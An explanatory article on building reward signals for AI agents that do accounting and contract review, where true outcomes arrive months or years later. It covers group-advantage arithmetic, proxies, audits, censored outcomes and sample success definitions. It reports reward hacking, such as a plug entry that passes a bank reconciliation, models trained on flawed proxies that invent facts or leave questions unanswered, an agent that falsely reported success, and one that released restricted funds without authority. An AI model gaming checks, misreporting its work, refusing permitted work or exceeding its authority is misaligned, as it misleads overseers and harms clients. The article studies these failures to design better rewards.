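# Designing reward signals for AI agents in professional work whose outcomes arrive late

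## How agents learn from rewards, and why professional work supplies them late

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries a task, receives a score, and changes so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. Developers use it to turn language models into agents, which are systems that work through a job over many steps, such as opening files, running calculations and posting entries. The method needs a steady supply of scores. A program that tests computer code can return one in seconds. For a tax return, the score that matters is whether the tax authority accepts the return after examining it, which may take years, if the authority examines it at all. Designing a reward for this kind of work means finding earlier signals that can stand in for the late result, then checking how well they predict it.

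### From a score to a changed model

The model in training is called the *policy* because it is in effect a rule for choosing actions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each action of a language model as the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the task and everything the model has written so far. One complete try at a task is an *attempt*, which papers call a rollout, and the number it receives is its *reward*. The training program then makes an *update*, adjusting the model's internal weights so that the choices in well-rewarded attempts become slightly more probable and those in badly rewarded attempts slightly less.

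A reward of 1 means little on a task that the policy always gets right, so the program needs something to compare it with. A common solution is to have the policy try the same task several times and to measure each attempt against the group. The difference is the attempt's *advantage*. Suppose an agent tries four times to match a company's ledger to its bank statement, and a checking program gives 1 to the attempt that succeeds and 0 to the others:

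- rewards: 1, 0, 0, 0
- mean: (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25
- advantages: +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25

The update reinforces the success three times as strongly as it discourages each failure. If three attempts had succeeded and one had failed, the figures would be +0.25 for each success and −0.75 for the failure, so the failure would have three times the effect of each success.

Published methods differ in how they scale this comparison. The best known, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards. Here that is about 0.43, so the advantages become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues argue against this division because it gives extra weight to tasks that the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails. They also object to dividing by the length of the answer, as GRPO does, because this reduces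 the penalty on long wrong answers. Another method, RLOO, compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts, giving +1 and −0.33 in the example, exactly four thirds of the plain figures. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats RLOO and GRPO as rescalings of a single comparison. The plain subtraction is enough to understand what a reward does to an agent.

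If every attempt in the group earns the same reward, whether all fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) traces this weakness to tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. The weakness matters a good deal for hard professional tasks, where every attempt may fail.

### Why code and mathematics came first

The early successes came from tasks whose answers a program could check. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, a rule determined the rewards for mathematics by checking the final answer, which the model had to write in a fixed format. For programming contests, a compiler ran the submitted code against test cases. The company avoided learned reward models (separate models trained to predict a quality score) for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them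 during long training runs.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei lists the properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. He adds that preparation can create some of these properties. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, for example, but once somebody has written thorough tests, every later submission takes almost no effort to check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that a checking program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is hard to game when the proxy equals the goal. A *proxy* is any early signal used in place of the result that people care about, and that condition is hard to meet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment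 of the field, cautions that checkable rewards are less noisy than human preferences but usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

A program can check some parts of accounting and legal work, such as whether columns add up or a cited clause exists. But it cannot check whether a provision for a doubtful debt is reasonable, and specialists who could are scarce. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which deals with agents in financial services, starts from the observation that these specialists don't have time to give as much feedback as reinforcement learning normally requires.

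Two jobs show the difficulty well. The first is the month-end close, in which accountants bring a company's books to a finished state for the month. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, built a test of such work around ten invented companies, each frozen at a close. Its 160 tasks fall into four groups:

- reconciliation, which means tying two sources together and explaining the differences;
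- data entry;
- variance analysis, which compares the month's figures with the budget or an earlier period;
- schedules and accruals, an accrual being a cost that the company has incurred but not yet paid or perhaps even received a bill for.

Accounting experts solved every task in advance and wrote the grading criteria, about 14 per task. The best of nine models met 56.4% of the criteria.

That figure doesn't show how rarely models completed a whole task perfectly. No model did so at least once in eight runs on more than 21.5% of tasks. If a trainer rewarded only perfect work and used groups of eight attempts, even the best model by this measure would get eight zeros on nearly four fifths of these tasks and learn nothing from them. Partial credit for each criterion would restore the signal, which is one attraction of rubrics, the weighted lists of criteria that experts write for judging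 an attempt.

The test can return its scores quickly because experts did the work beforehand, as Wei describes. A real company's March accounts have no answer key. Its owners want books that will pass the *financial audit*, the independent examination of the accounts that typically follows the end of the year, and need no correction afterwards.

The second job is contract review. An agent reads a supplier's draft on behalf of a client, marks the risky clauses and proposes changes. Say the draft limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, and the agent lets it pass. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the supplier ever fails badly, whether the two sides then fall out, and how a court reads the clause. The answer may come in three years. For most contracts it probably never comes, because the parties perform their obligations and don't look at the document again. CFA Institute,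 the association of investment professionals, notes the same problem in investment, giving the example of a hedge that proves its worth only in a market crisis months later.

### How many scores training needs

The quantities involved make waiting impossible. In Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the policies are small by current standards, with one to two billion parameters. Each training run still took 600 steps, with 64 prompts at each step and 8 attempts at each prompt:

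600 × 64 × 8 = 307,200 scored attempts.

The steps also have to happen in order. The policy makes 512 attempts, the program updates it, and the updated policy makes the next 512. If each reward took three years to arrive, each round would take at least three years, and the full run would last 1,800 years. Running more agents in parallel would make each round larger but would not make the next one start sooner.

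The group comparison also faces an obstacle that faster courts would not remove. It needs outcomes from several attempts at the same task, but only one attempt can be used in practice. A company issues one set of March accounts, and a client signs one version of the contract. The other seven attempts are never used, so nobody learns what their outcomes would have been. Late results therefore tend to arrive with no group to compare them against.

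### Two kinds of delay

Writing on reinforcement learning uses "delayed reward" for two problems that have little to do with each other.

An agent may have to work for a long time before it receives a single score. Benchek and colleagues allowed up to 500 steps per task. If an agent reconciles the bank account correctly at step 40 and miscalculates an accrual at step 310, one poor score at the end doesn't show which step was wrong. The basic group method assigns the same advantage to every token in the attempt, so it penalizes the correct reconciliation as much as the miscalculated accrual. This makes learning slow and wasteful, but the score still arrives when the agent stops working. A trainer can address the slow learning by running more attempts or scoring intermediate steps.

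The other delay, which sets professional work apart from a long programming task, starts only after the agent has finished. For example, a client might sign a contract two years before the supplier misses a delivery. More computing power does not shorten that wait, and scoring intermediate steps does not reveal how the contract will turn out.

The two kinds of delay are easy to confuse because a long task can cover a long period on paper. Penrose Labs, a research team, built a test called AccountingBench from one year of a real software company's financial records and had models close the company's books. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the human accountants' after the first month, and got worse as the months went on. The test contains only the first kind of delay,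 because the full year's records and a human accountant's version of the books already existed, so a developer can run through all twelve months without waiting for any of them.

Historical data can sometimes remove the second kind as well. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast events, such as elections and court decisions, that had already happened. They restricted the model to news from before a cutoff date, had it make four forecasts per event, scored each against what followed, and subtracted the group's mean from each score. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the trained model's squared error fell by 27%. The method works because the model could not affect the event. A court decides a case the same way whether the model gave it a 30% or a 70% chance, so one historical outcome can score all four forecasts. Past contracts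 are harder to use this way because the archive records what happened under the clause the parties signed, but not what would have happened under the clause an agent would have proposed. Old outcomes can therefore train an agent to predict trouble much more directly than to prevent it.

### Three sources of feedback

When the true outcome arrives late, a developer can draw rewards from three sources. The first is late outcomes, the actual results once they arrive. The second is the *sampled audit*, a costly, trusted check of a selected share of the agent's attempts, usually by an expert. It is unrelated to a financial audit. The third is fast proxies, which include automatic checks, rubric grades and predictions of the late result.

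| Source | Speed | Cost per attempt | Coverage | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late outcomes | Months to years | Often low, once the result is known | Only work that somebody used, and only where a result became visible | Closest to what matters, but luck and other people's decisions affect it |
| Sampled audits | Hours to days | High | A selected share | High, within the limits of the expert's skill and information |
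| Fast proxies | Seconds to minutes | Very low to moderate | Every attempt | Uneven, and likely to fall as training pushes against them |

Only the fast proxies can supply 307,200 scores within weeks. Expert reviews of that many attempts, at half an hour each, would take 153,600 hours. So developers will have to use proxies for nearly all day-to-day training. Sampled audits and late outcomes are too scarce for that, but they can show where a proxy is wrong.

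### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy without raising real quality. Suppose the automatic check in the bank reconciliation example tests only whether the ledger and the bank statement agree. They differ by $4,180, and the documents do not explain why. Three of the four attempts report the difference and hand it to a person, as a careful bookkeeper would. The fourth makes the totals match by posting $4,180 to "miscellaneous expense" with nothing to support it, which accountants call a *plug entry*. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.25 three times and +0.75 once, and the update makes plug entries more likely and honest reports less likely. The arithmetic is the same as in the first example and does not distinguish the two cases. This can happen without any intention to cheat, as long as one attempt in four posts a plug entry by chance. It is a form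 of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

To measure how much a proxy overrates an attempt, a developer needs a *reference grade*, the best available judgement of the attempt's quality. The *proxy gap* is the proxy's rating minus the reference grade. Wang and colleagues, who call this gap rent, tracked it while training small models against learned reward models, using two stronger reward models to supply the reference grade. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the improvement on the proxy was not matched by improvement in the reference grade. Real quality stopped rising but did not collapse. The tasks were general chat prompts and the reference grades also came from models, so the percentages should not be applied to accounting, though the overall pattern is more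 likely to hold there.

The policies learned different habits depending on the proxy's flaw. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of probes. The rates before this training were already 83% and 95%, so the proxy mostly preserved a bad habit and made it slightly worse. The other reward model favoured displays of diligence, and policies trained against it left far more plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how the user might look up the answer instead. The share left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% in one family of models and from 21% to 98% in the other. In contract review, the first habit would lead an agent to cite nonexistent authorities, and the second would lead it to refer clauses to a lawyer instead of reviewing them.

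## Deciding what counts as success and failure

Developers can't measure how far a proxy overrates an attempt until they have defined a good attempt. The obvious criteria are that a month-end close leaves the books right and that a contract review protects the client, but graders also need to know how to score a $40 rounding difference, a sensible estimate that later proved wrong, or an agent that stopped and asked for help. If developers leave these cases open, they will settle them by accident through whatever the first checking program happens to reward.

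### Later events that reveal bad work

An event such as a tax examination or a lawsuit usually reveals the true outcome. Each kind of event has its own delay, covers only part of the work, and depends partly on things the agent did not influence.

Tax has the best figures on how often work is examined. US law generally gives the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the national tax authority, three years from filing to assess more tax, with a longer limit for large omissions of income and none for fraud. The IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026) treats 2021 as the latest tax year for which the three-year period has ended. By September 2025 the IRS had examined, or started to examine, about 0.3% of individual returns and 0.4% of corporation returns for that year. The rate was 0.2% for the corporations with the smallest balance sheets and 36% for those with assets of $20 billion or more. Staffing probably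 matters too. Morgan Lewis' *Corporate audits remain high impact despite lower audit counts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the IRS closed fewer examinations in fiscal 2025 and ended the year with substantially fewer employees.

For published accounts, the clearest sign of failure is a correction. When a US public company finds a serious error, it must warn investors to stop relying on the old figures and then issue corrected ones, which accountants call a "Big R" restatement. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these companies' auditors, reports in *Data Points* (2025) that around 3% of companies a year made such restatements from 2005 to 2024. About 29% of the restating companies had changed auditor in the previous year, compared with 11% of all companies. These rates imply that roughly 8% of companies with a new auditor restated, versus 2.4%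 of the others. New auditors may find errors their predecessors missed, or trouble in the accounts may drive the old auditor away, but these counts aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

A change in the rules can have the same effect. In 2021, restatements by the class of filers that includes most small public companies rose by 451% to 1,136, according to *Restatements* (2025). Most came from SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy a business. Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements* links the surge to new guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on how SPACs should account for their warrants and redeemable shares, so the rise does not mean that bookkeeping became more careless.

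Inspection findings are a third candidate, though they concern the auditor's work and bear on the bookkeeper's only indirectly. The PCAOB reviews selected audits each year and reports those in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the share of reviewed audits with such findings at the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. One of the firms, EY, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, noting that the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. *Global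 Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey* (Ho, 2026) describes a worldwide survey in which the share of inspected audits with a finding rose from 34% to 35%. This is weak evidence about four American firms, but it does not suggest a general leap in quality. If a developer had used the PCAOB's findings as a reward, the agent's record would have improved sharply in 2025 even if its work had stayed the same.

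Legal work has no comparable figures. Most contracts are private and unregistered, so there is no way to calculate what share of them lead to disputes. The law does set deadlines for filing a lawsuit. The Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted in some form, generally allows four years from a breach to sue over a sale of goods, and New York generally allows three years for a malpractice claim against a lawyer. The result of a lawsuit comes after it is filed, so it can arrive later than these deadlines.

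| Later event | Typical delay | Share of work it reaches | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax examination | Generally up to three years from filing for an assessment | 0.3% of individual and 0.4% of corporation returns for 2021 (IRS) | The taxpayer's size; the authority's staff and priorities |
| Correction of accounts | Months to years | About 3% of US public companies a year for serious errors (PCAOB); no such count for private companies | A new auditor; new accounting guidance |
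| Inspection finding | Often more than a year after the accounts' year-end | 64 audits reviewed at each of the four largest firms in 2025 (Ho and Flook) | Which audits the inspectors pick; how strict they are |
| Later reversal of an entry | The next close, or the year-end | No official count, but the ledger shows every case | Reversals planned in advance; bills that arrive later |
| Court judgment | Often years after signing | Very small; most disputes end earlier | Evidence, the judge, the opponent's lawyers |
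| Appeal | Usually 30 days to file in a US federal civil case, then months or years | Only cases with a ruling to challenge | The appeal court's deference to the trial judge; new precedents |
| Settlement | Any time after a dispute begins | Unknown; terms are often confidential | Legal costs, need for cash, the wish to keep trading |
| Dispute over a clause | Any time in the contract's life, or after it | Unknown | Whether the other side performs; market prices |
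| Malpractice claim | Years; in New York generally up to three just to sue | Unknown | The size of the client's loss; whether the client blames the lawyer |

The reversal of an entry looks the most promising because it comes soonest and leaves a record. But some reversals are good practice. An accountant who expects a December electricity bill of $9,000 records an accrual for that amount, reverses it on January 1, and records the actual bill when it comes. A developer would have to separate planned reversals like this one from those that repair a mistake, or the agent would learn to avoid accruals.

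### Why silence is not success

For most work, none of these events ever happens, and counting all of that work as successful produces a score that barely depends on its quality. Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 corporation returns and the IRS examines about 40 of them, which is the 2021 rate. Among the 2021 corporation examinations that the IRS had closed, 37% ended with no change, so perhaps 15 of the 40 would pass and 25 would need correcting. If unexamined returns count as successes, the agent scores 99.75%. It would still score 99.6% if all 40 needed correcting.

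A return that the IRS may still examine has a *censored outcome*, meaning nobody has observed the result yet. The IRS has so far examined 0.15% of corporation returns for 2023, little more than a third of the rate for 2021, but it cautions that the percentages for recent years may rise because it can still open examinations. A developer who compared an agent's 2023 returns with its 2021 returns would see fewer problems in the newer ones simply because examiners had had less time to find them.

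Waiting three years doesn't fully solve this. Once the limit passes, the client can usually stop worrying about the return, but nobody has learned whether the figures were right. So a record of outcomes needs at least three values: passed a real test, failed one, and unknown. It also needs the date each outcome was last checked, because statistical methods for correcting censored outcomes depend on how long each item has been observed.

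### Judging the result or judging the work

Even when the outcome is known, it may be a poor measure of the work. The side with a sound legal brief can lose because a witness changes his story, and a careless tax return may never be audited. Evaluators can instead judge whether the agent did what a competent professional would have done with the information available at the time.

Audit inspectors already judge an opinion by the evidence behind it. A serious finding in PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) means that the firm lacked sufficient evidence when it issued its opinion, though the client's accounts may still have been correct. Counts and percentages from Ho and Flook imply that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39 of 312 audits by the six largest firms, or one in eight. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's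 association, reports that one of these led to a restatement. Some of the other 38 may involve errors that nobody has found, since inspectors see the auditor's files but have no direct access to the company's books. Even so, a reward based on restatements would have treated nearly all of the poorly supported opinions as good work.

In training, an agent skipping a check that matters in one task out of a hundred would earn the same reward as a careful agent on the other 99, and would finish sooner.

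People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its result. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five experiments on this tendency, which they called outcome bias. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a seven-point scale from +3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation itself. His physician went ahead. In one version the man recovered, and in another he died. The students gave the decision higher ratings when the operation succeeded, although they understood that they had all the relevant information the physician had.

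Experiments with money gambles had similar results. The students rated a choice higher when the rejected option turned out badly. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but they let outcomes affect them anyway. These were students judging invented cases, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a senior lawyer reviewing a file. Still, an easy precaution is to give the expert the file as it stood on the day of the decision and withhold what happened next.

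There is still an argument for grading on results. Baron and Hershey told their subjects everything the physician knew, but a grader of professional work seldom has such complete information, so a bad result can be evidence that the work was poor. If a customer defaults two months after the close, someone may look again and find a report of its overdue invoices that the agent never opened. Professional standards can also be wrong, and even a grader who applies a poor standard perfectly will never learn from the files alone that it is poor.

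The professional standard should determine the grade of each attempt. After a bad result, a reviewer should recheck the file and change the grade only if they find something the agent could have known. Results pooled over hundreds of attempts can test the standard itself. If contracts that met the standard lead to disputes as often as contracts that failed it, the standard needs rewriting.

### Which errors count

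Professional standards allow for some error. Accountants call an error *material* if it is large or important enough to influence the people who rely on the accounts. According to Ideagen's *2023 restatements report*, a company reissues its accounts to correct a material error, and uses a revision or a later adjustment to correct a smaller one.

A percentage threshold is a useful first test of whether an error is serious, but it isn't enough on its own. SEC staff took this position in 1999 guidance on rules of thumb such as 5%. Suppose a company reports a quarterly profit of $602,000, including an unsupported credit of $4,180, and its bank loan requires a profit of at least $600,000. The credit is only 0.7% of the profit, but removing it lowers the profit to $597,820, which breaks the terms of the loan. A definition of success therefore needs to list the circumstances in which a small error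 is serious.

Errors of the same size can also have very different costs depending on their direction. Say a lawyer spends $50 worth of time dismissing a harmless clause that the agent flagged, while a missed bad clause costs the client $5,000 on average. If *p* is the probability that the clause is bad, flagging is worthwhile when

*p* × 5,000 > (1 − *p*) × 50,

which holds once *p* exceeds about 1%. A grader that counted both mistakes equally would put the threshold at 50%, and an agent trained on those grades would stay silent about clauses with a one-in-three chance of doing serious harm. The dollar figures here are invented, and real ones will be rough. Even a rough ratio is much better than the ratio of one to one that comes from not choosing.

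Some acts, such as making a plug entry or inventing a court decision, should fail an attempt whatever else it achieves. If such an act only loses points, good work elsewhere can make up for it. With 14 equal criteria, a close with one plug entry and 13 good answers scores 93%. Exceeding one's authority should also fail an attempt. Benchek and colleagues describe a model that treated a program director's report as a donor's written authorization and released $15,000 of restricted money. The list of such acts should stay short, and a reviewer should be able to establish each one from the file. "No unreasonable estimates" doesn't qualify because two good accountants may disagree about whether an estimate is reasonable.

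### When asking for help is success

Sometimes the agent should stop without finishing the task, as with the unexplained $4,180 difference in the bank reconciliation. A reward given only for completed tasks would penalize stopping.

But if every escalation earns full credit, an agent can avoid ever being wrong by referring everything to a person. The chat models that Wang and colleagues trained drifted in this direction when their proxy favoured displays of diligence. So an escalation should count as success only if the agent could not settle the matter from the available records, or if the decision belonged to somebody else. The agent should also have done all the work that didn't depend on the answer, and asked a question that the recipient can act on. For example, "The bank shows a $4,180 withdrawal on March 28 with no invoice; who approved it?" asks for one fact, whereas "Please review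 the bank reconciliation" leaves the recipient to do the whole job.

In doubtful cases, comparing costs gives a rough test of whether the agent should ask. If a wrong entry takes $600 of staff time to find and repair, and a question takes $30 of the controller's time, asking is cheaper on average when the chance of error is above 5%.

It is hard to test whether an agent knows when to refuse a task or ask for clarification, and there is little evidence on it. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which one of these was the right response, partly because such tasks need a person to respond. They acknowledge that this leaves out something staff accountants do constantly, so a high score on their test is weak evidence that an agent has this skill.

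### One set of attempts, very different scores

The same benchmark, APEX-Accounting, shows how much depends on the definition, because its builders scored the same runs in several ways.

The builders took unusual care in defining right answers. A group of 42 accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, wrote the material. The builders started each invented company from a short profile, then specified every file and task and recorded the contradictions they had planted for the agent to catch. Software generated most of the files under expert review. For each task, an expert wrote a brief request of the kind a manager might send, a model answer, and a list of pass-or-fail criteria, each covering one fact or judgement in the final answer. Independent experts then solved 20 of the tasks from scratch and disagreed with the model answers on only 3 of 276 criteria, which is good evidence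 that a second professional would reach the same answers.

A language model then graded each answer, and on a sample of 1,687 criteria it agreed with the majority of three experts 97.1% of the time. The main score, Mean Criteria@3, uses three of a model's eight runs at each task. It is the share of criteria met in each run, averaged over the runs and then over the tasks. Pass^8 is far stricter:

Pass^8 = tasks on which all eight runs met every criterion / all tasks.

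| Model | Mean Criteria@3 | Every criterion met, single run | Every criterion met in at least one of eight runs | Every criterion met in all eight (Pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |

Each of the three models ranks first under at least one definition. The differences in the last column amount to about one task, so they mean little, but all three models' scores fall steeply from left to right. None of the other six models scored higher on Pass^8.

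Some of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If an agent met each of 14 criteria 95% of the time, independently, it would meet all of them in 0.95^14, or 49%, of runs. The chance of doing so eight times in a row would be about 0.3%. So a low Pass^8 doesn't by itself mean that a model is bad at accounting. The builders also selected for difficulty, starting with 599 candidates and keeping the companies on which three leading models scored worst, so these percentages don't estimate performance on an ordinary month's books.

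But partial credit can also make an answer look better than it is. In one published example from a separate practice set, the task was to check how a law firm had recorded costs paid on behalf of clients. The model reconciled the ledgers, found a $2,950 labelling error, and concluded that the accounts needed no dollar adjustment. It missed the central error in the task, which was that the firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense instead of an asset. A client relying on this answer would have been left with incorrect accounts, yet it scored 46% because it met 11 of 24 criteria and every criterion carried the same weight.

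Training on tasks this hard almost requires partial credit. A measure like Pass^8 is more suitable for deciding whether an agent may close the books unsupervised, provided that the criteria cover only errors that matter. A definition of success has to serve both purposes, so it should distinguish errors that fail an attempt from those that only lower its score.

### A definition for the month-end close

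The thresholds in this definition and the next are examples that each client would replace.

1. The task is to close one company's books for one month, using the records available on the closing date and the accounting rules then in force.
2. The close succeeds if a competent accountant with the same records, and no knowledge of later events, would approve it without a material change.
3. Every balance must agree with its supporting record, or the agent must list the difference and what it did to explain it. Every accrual must state its basis.
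4. An error is material above 2% of the month's normal profit. It is material at any size if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a breach of a loan's terms, or conceals a payment that nobody authorized. Smaller errors lower the grade.
5. An estimate passes if its method and inputs were reasonable on the closing date. A later bill for a different amount does not change the grade.
6. The attempt fails outright if the agent posts a plug entry, invents or alters a document, changes a closed month without approval, or releases restricted money without the required authorization.
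7. Escalation succeeds if the records could not settle the matter or the agent lacked authority to decide it. The agent must give the amount, the evidence and a specific question, and must finish the unaffected work. Handing over a matter that the records could settle lowers the grade.
8. Unplanned reversals, restatements and findings from the year-end financial audit reopen the file. The reviewer changes the grade only for something that the agent could have known. Until one of these tests has reached the work, its later outcome is "unknown".

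### A definition for contract review

1. The task is to review a supplier's draft for one client, using the client's written instructions, the documents supplied and the law on the date of the review.
2. The review succeeds if a competent commercial lawyer would send it to the client without adding a serious risk or correcting serious advice.
3. A risk is serious if it could cost the client more than a year's fees under the contract, stop its business from operating, or put it in breach of the law. Missing a serious risk fails the attempt. Flagging a harmless clause lowers the grade by about a hundredth as much, and a review that buries the serious points under dozens of harmless ones also fails.
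4. Each proposed change must do what the accompanying note claims, and must not contradict another clause. The agent should leave acceptable wording alone, since needless edits delay the deal.
5. The attempt fails outright if the agent cites an authority that does not exist, misquotes the draft, discloses confidential information to the other side, or accepts a term on the client's behalf without permission.
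6. Commercial choices belong to the client. If the supplier offers to cap its liability at one year's fees, the agent should work out what the cap leaves uncovered, recommend a response and ask for a decision. It should resolve ordinary drafting points itself.
7. The reviewer grades the advice that the agent gave, even if the client rejected it or the supplier refused the change.
8. A dispute, settlement, judgment or malpractice claim reopens the file if it involves a clause that the agent reviewed or should have proposed. Losing the dispute does not prove that the advice was bad, and winning does not prove that it was good. A contract with no dispute has an unknown outcome, recorded with the date of the last check and whether the contract is still running.

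## Building automatic checks for the parts that can be verified

Several requirements in the two definitions can be checked without professional judgement. A program can check whether the ledger's cash balance equals the balance on the bank statement, or whether a clause quoted in a review note appears in the draft. Automating these checks frees the experts' time for questions only they can answer.

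### Splitting a task

Most accounting questions are partly checkable. For example, a company sets aside a provision for doubtful debts because some customers may not pay. A program can confirm that the agent included every unpaid invoice, counted the days overdue correctly, and multiplied each age group by the percentage the agent chose for it. It can't confirm that 20% is the right percentage for invoices more than 90 days late, since that depends on who the customers are and how they have paid before.

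Similarly, a program can check only some parts of a contract. If the agent proposes a higher cap on the supplier's liability, a program can confirm that the new wording uses terms the contract defines and refers to clauses that exist. It can't determine whether the client should hold out for the higher cap, which is a commercial question.

Designers can find the verifiable parts of a job by going through it step by step and looking for a record or formula that settles whether each step was done correctly. If two competent accountants could read the same records and still disagree, the step needs a grader. It also helps to name each check after what the program compares. "Ledger cash equals statement cash" is a better name than "cash is correct", because an agent can make the two figures equal without making the books right.

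### What the main checks prove

Under double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction has equal debits and credits, so a program can check whether a ledger's total debits equal its total credits. Even when the totals match, entries may be missing or in the wrong account. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six models the invoices, bank statements and contracts of invented businesses and had them write the entries and a balance sheet. Grok-4.3 submitted only 40% of the expected entries, and its balance sheet matched the entries it had submitted but was incomplete.

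A better check recomputes the balance sheet from the agent's own entries. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47% of ordinary cases, but the balance sheet it reported was correct in only 7%. When Tumpati and colleagues showed three models such discrepancies and allowed one revision, correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. However, the models became worse at identifying documents that contradicted each other. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell by 52 points and Qwen 3 235B's by 17, while Gemini 3 Flash's fall of 13 points could be chance. The models received feedback on a single answer and were not trained on it, but training a model with a reward for balancing would probably have similar effects.

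Agreement with the bank statement is stronger evidence because the agent did not write the statement. It proves that the company's recorded cash matches an outside record on a given date, but not why the money moved. Two errors of equal size can also cancel out.

A program can check tax by applying the official rates to the relevant figures. If those figures come from the agent, the check shows only that the agent calculated the tax correctly from them. For example, if the agent deducts the full price of a $50,000 machine in a year when the law allows only part of it, the program will confirm the wrong tax. Taking the figures from invoices and exemption certificates catches some of these errors, but somebody still has to decide how the law treats each item. Models are weak at this too. In *FinBalance*, contradictions about tax paid on purchases, or about which jurisdiction's tax applied,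 were among the hardest for models to identify.

A program can look up a cited case or statute and compare the quoted words with the original, which catches invented cases and misquotations. A grader has to judge whether the passage supports the agent's argument. The closest evidence comes from accounting, where 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong supporting documents. Stronger instructions about citation lowered that rate by only 1.4 percentage points, whereas removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. A check that a cited document exists would pass any wrong document that was in the file.

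Many jobs end with a change to a company's records, which a program can check by comparing the database with the state it should be in. In *OfficePrism*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2027) built 420 office tasks for an invented organization, covering seven business functions, including finance and legal affairs. For each task, they stored a sequence of actions that completes it, replayed the sequence in a fresh copy of the database, and compared the result with the state the agent had left. A language model separately judged whether the agent's work and written answer matched the expected response.

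Across 124 combinations of model and surrounding software, the median pass rate was 74.9% for the answer, 82.6% for the database and 67.9% for both together. Rewarding only the answer or only the database would reinforce a fair amount of work that failed the other check. In one case, a user asked an agent to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent stored the text "False" where the system needed a logical false value. The system treats any non-empty text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on, but the agent reported success.

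The database test also has weaknesses. If a task only requires looking something up, an agent can pass the database test by changing nothing. This probably helps explain why every combination scored at least 73.6% on the database, although one scored just 24.8% on the answers. Exact comparison also fails when the agent has to write a note, because many wordings are acceptable. For the 104 tasks of this sort, Liu and colleagues had a language model judge the text as part of the database test.

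### A plug entry that passes the reconciliation

Suppose that at the end of April the ledger shows $86,300 in the bank account and the statement shows $82,100. Nothing in the file explains the $4,200 difference. The agent posts this entry:

- debit miscellaneous expense, $4,200;
- credit cash, $4,200.

Ledger cash is now $82,100, so the reconciliation passes. The books also balance, because the debit equals the credit. An attempt that leaves the books alone and reports the difference fails the reconciliation, as in the earlier bank example. Two further checks reverse the result:

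| Check | Attempt with the plug entry | Attempt that reports the difference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debits equal credits | Pass | Pass | Seconds of computing |
| Ledger cash equals statement cash | Pass | Fail | Seconds of computing |
| Every entry has a source document | Fail | Pass | Labelling documents; rules for entries that have none |
| Ledger still agrees with the bank after May's documents | Fail | Pass | A further month of consistent files |

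For the source-document check, the program should compare the amount, date and counterparty of each entry with the document it cites. The document must have been in the file at the start, or the agent could write its own memo and cite that. The program should also reject an invoice that already supports another entry.

A document can be real and still not authorize what the agent did. *Interlock* (2026) describes a payroll close in which Qwen3.6-27B marked a $35 refund as authorized based on an approval for a time correction. To catch this error, a program needs data on what kind of action each approval covers.

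The larger problem is legitimate entries with no outside document, such as depreciation or an accrual for a bill that has not arrived. If 40 of a month's 300 entries are like this and the check rejects them, it will fail even an agent that closes the books honestly. A developer can have the check accept a supporting calculation instead, but the agent could then disguise a plug entry as an accrual.

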